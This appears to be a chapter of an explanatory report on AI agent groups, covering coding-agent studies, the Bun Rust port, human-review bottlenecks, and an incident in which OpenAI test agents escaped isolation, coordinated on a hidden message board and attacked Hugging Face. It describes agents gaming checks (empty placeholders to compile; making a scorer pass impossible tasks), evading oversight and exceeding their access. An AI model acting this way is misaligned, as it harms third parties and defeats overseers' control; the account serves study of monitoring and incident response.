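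Better models also make a single agent harder to beat. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, sub-agents added an average of 8.8 percentage points with GPT-5.6 Sol but only 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Much of the older model's gain probably came from extra checking. When Lyu and colleagues told a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent to study the working copy before writing code, its score rose by 6.7 points. A single GPT-6.1 Sol agent did not need this instruction, but it took 67 minutes on average, compared with 32 for the older model. Sub-agents cut the newer model's time by 11 per cent, so they may become more useful for saving time than for improving the result.

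The evidence that the gain is shrinking isn't secure. Those 16 tasks include ten hard ones that Lyu and colleagues drew at random, and on these ten the median gain rose from 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Two runs of the same setup on the same task also differ by about 7 points on average, which is as large as most of these gains.

Other limits come from the task and will remain when models improve. If a step needs the result of the previous one, no agent can start it until the previous step is finished. Nor can an agent test a whole program before someone has connected its parts. Faster agents also do not shorten outside delays.

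How well a job divides also depends partly on how the agents design it. In Lyu and colleagues' long runs, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent typically wrote its program in one file, while GPT-6.1 Sol split its program across 21 files. Separate files are easier to divide among agents, so better models may create more work that a group can do in parallel. But splitting a program can break it when the modules depend closely on each other. On one of the long jobs, a compiler, the group's final result was worse than the single agent's.

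## AI agents in the field and the response of institutions

The groups of agents that wrote software in the laboratory had at most about 20 helpers and worked for hours. In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used up to 64 agents at a time to translate Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who already knew the program would have needed about a year, or 33 times as long, but nobody has tried it by hand. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, the model he used.

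### Eleven days to port Bun

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig. Sumner wanted it in Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash. He organized the agents into about 50 workflows. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote the code, two others saw only the changes and looked for faults in them, and a fourth applied the corrections.

Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to translate each common pattern, and Claude turned those decisions into a guide for the other agents. He then tried the process on three files. Even so, about two minutes into the full run of 1,448 files, agents began undoing each other's work in the code they shared. Giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the commands that had caused the trouble and split the agents among four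 copies, 16 to each.

These agents had little of the freedom that Boyd wanted for junior leaders. Sumner watched their output and, when something went wrong, changed the instructions for a whole workflow. Once, when he asked for code that would compile, agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He added a rule for the reviewing agents, and the problem ended within a few hours. A central commander of AI agents who notices a shared misunderstanding can therefore correct it faster than an army could, since the army would have to retrain its lieutenants.

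At their peak, the agents porting Bun to Rust wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but that code didn't work yet. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the time spent writing code at about two days and the time spent fixing compiler errors at about 12 hours. The agents spent most of the remaining time getting the program to run and pass its tests. Some tests take more than a minute however fast the agents think, and one slow search command could freeze the disk for minutes. If the agents had written all the code instantly, the port would still have taken about nine days.

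Sumner merged the new code on May 14, and Anthropic's coding tool used it from June 17. But when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked on July 19, 66 days after the merge, the latest numbered release of Bun was still the one from May 12. The wait had already lasted six times as long as the port itself. The team had spent part of that time on 11 rounds of security review and on fixing 19 faults that the port introduced. Some of the wait may also have been for other improvements planned for the same release.

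The job suited agents unusually well. Bun already had a test suite that made over a million checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so the agents could find most of their mistakes without asking a person. Sumner read much of the code, but he didn't have to approve each of the million lines the port added.

### More code than people can review

Most companies rely on people to check code changes. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues normally review before they are merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025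 to 44.3 in April 2026.

AI probably caused only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared developers who had adopted the tools with coworkers in the same month and estimated a gain of about 1.46-fold. Developers chose when to start using AI, so even this estimate is uncertain. The gain is also far smaller than the speed at which an agent can write code would suggest, even though the company did not limit spending on the tools.

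The company hired or found more reviewers, but not nearly enough to keep up.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the percentages cover the same periods as the totals, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, while the number with written human comments rose by about two thirds. People were therefore doing more careful reviews than before, but not three times as many.

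Careful review also got slower. Before the rush, 90% of pull requests with written comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked near 114 hours in 2025 and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes skipped this human step, which is largely how the company kept its extra speed.

It isn't clear what the company lost by doing this. Developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, so human reviewers may have been catching fewer serious faults than people assumed. But He and colleagues couldn't measure outages, hidden defects or how hard the code will be to maintain, and these problems might take longer to appear.

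*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organizations and found less human review where there was more evidence of automation. For contributors it calls "fleet operators", the share of pull requests with a human review fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole gap between them and other contributors.

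The gains shrink further before they reach users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Successive generations of AI tools raised their coding activity by a cumulative 180 per cent. According to MIT Sloan, this led to only 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases. Each release may contain more than it used to, so the 30 per cent could understate the gain, but the researchers also found no increase in total use across four app marketplaces.

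Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by treating human work as a weak link. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to replace the other. If the two start out equally important and AI's contribution grows to 2.8 times its original size while human effort stays the same, output rises by about 24 per cent under the standard formula. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 per cent.

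These are averages for organizations where people still decided what to build, checked it and released it. A rival that let agents do those things would be slowed down less, but it would give up whatever protection the people provided.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure how well they could attack software. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they found a way to leave messages through a shared service that supplied software packages. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. They began working together on ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

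*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The timeline below combines the paper's findings with OpenAI's incident report, published on the same day in August.

| Date in 2026 | Agents | People |
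|---|---|---|
| By May 26 | Left each other notes during training and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed both around this time |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the shared service | OpenAI staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, made fixes and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | – |
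| July 11–13 | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 |
| July 16 | – | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| July 19–21 | – | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, began containment and told the public the next day |
| August 26 | – | OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports |

The agents organized themselves quickly. Within a few hours of the first message, over 50 had joined the board and sent more than a thousand messages. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says they had developed a shared way to cheat within four hours.

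One agent then became a coordinator. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. The agents also developed conventions for claiming work and telling others to stop. Their organization fell between a strict hierarchy and a group of equals, and nobody had spent years training them to work this way.

On July 11, one agent found a weakness at Hugging Face and another confirmed it on the board. Hundreds of agents left what they were doing and joined the attack. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours joined quickly. Boyd worried that a force would lose cohesion if it shifted its main effort too often. This group made at least one large shift within hours, without a headquarters to order it.

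As a group, the agents could also run experiments that a lone agent would have had no reason to try. Some agents with little time left took risks that could ruin their own tasks, so the others could learn from the result. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached.

But the group wasted much of its effort. Its coordinator complained of duplicated work, and attempts to share equipment sometimes ended in conflict. Some experiments crashed the agents that ran them.

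The agents wasted the most effort on a false belief they shared. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing their tasks, but they concluded from a research paper about the test that the scorer would also check how they had found each answer. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the answers would have been accepted. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round it. Useful discoveries spread quickly on the message board, but this belief spread just as well, and apparently no agent tested it by submitting an answer.

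The group may also have depended too much on its coordinators. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running, including every central coordinator Wijk and colleagues had identified in the attack, and activity fell sharply. The attack had also produced little that helped with the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue. The investigators don't know why so many runs ended together.

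### Slow to notice, slow to decide, slow to act

An institution can lose time before it notices a problem, while it decides what to do, or while it carries out the decision. OpenAI's dates make it possible to roughly separate these three delays.

| From | To | Time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team sees the agents' notes (about May 26) | Leaders of incident response still don't grasp their importance (July 6) | About 6 weeks | Detection: the information didn't reach the right people |
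| Staff trace an alert to the test (June 27) | OpenAI takes the service offline (July 5) | 8 days | Decision: staff advised that the test need not stop |
| A new alert arrives (July 5) | OpenAI takes the service offline | Same day | Little delay |
| The attack begins (July 11) | OpenAI notices suspicious activity (July 19) | 8 days | Detection |
| OpenAI notices (July 19) | It begins containment (July 20) | 1 day | Investigation and action |

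OpenAI usually acted within about a day once it understood that it had a serious problem. Detection took eight of the nine days between the start of the attack and containment, so acting instantly after that would have saved only one day. On June 27, staff looked into the alert and found the right test but misjudged what it meant, so a faster decision would have let the agents continue sooner.

The fixes in early July had a similar problem. In two days OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, but the people in charge hadn't realized how much the agents were communicating. By July 8 the agents had another message board and another way out. In Boyd's terms, OpenAI's response fitted the previous situation, although the agents weren't trying to confuse anyone there.

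Hugging Face was quicker. It took about two days from the start of the attack to notice it, decide what to do and cut the agents off. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

In Australia, agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on June 18, and the government received notice on September 10, 84 days later. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI informed the company nine days after the attack began. The two Medicare dates don't show whether the delay came from failing to notice the access, debating whether to report it, or sending the report. Each cause would need a different remedy. Better monitoring, for example, wouldn't speed up a company's decision to report access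 it already knows about.

OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. If so, the eight days were due more to where OpenAI chose to use that monitoring than to how fast people can respond. Its plans since the attack include tighter network controls, automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and more centralized incident response. These measures mostly address detection and decision, where OpenAI lost the most time.

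Understanding the agents' work afterwards took far longer than the work itself. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in free computing credits. Because they had over a thousand very long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they warn that these agents were often unreliable. Their report appeared 44 days after the attack ended. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and its own response was outside their remit, so the account of who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, comes only from OpenAI.

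### What a few incidents can settle

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot". The attack shows that a large group of agents can organize itself and do real harm before its operator notices. This is a good reason to improve monitoring, but it doesn't show who would win a contest between agents and an institution.

Neither company was in such a contest. The agents wanted information about a test and happened to look for it at Hugging Face. Hugging Face was defending itself against an intruder it hadn't identified. OpenAI owned the computers the agents ran on and could have stopped them at any time, which an opponent usually can't do.

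It is also hard to tell how much the agents' speed mattered. The attack lasted about two days, and OpenAI noticed something wrong eight days after it began, so agents working at a quarter of the speed could have done the same things by then. Speed did make a difference against Hugging Face, which cut the agents off after two days. Slower agents would have got only part of the way in that time.

The known cases are also a poor sample, because an attempt that monitoring stops in the first minute is less likely to be reported publicly than one that reaches another company. Even if the Hugging Face and Medicare cases were a random sample, and people were too slow in both, the share of all cases in which people are too slow could be as low as 22 per cent, within the usual statistical margin.

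Institutions can use agents too. The software company that He and colleagues studied moved much of its checking to AI within months, and a company under attack could do the same with its defences. In a fair contest, an institution would expect the agents trying to beat it and have comparable agents of its own.
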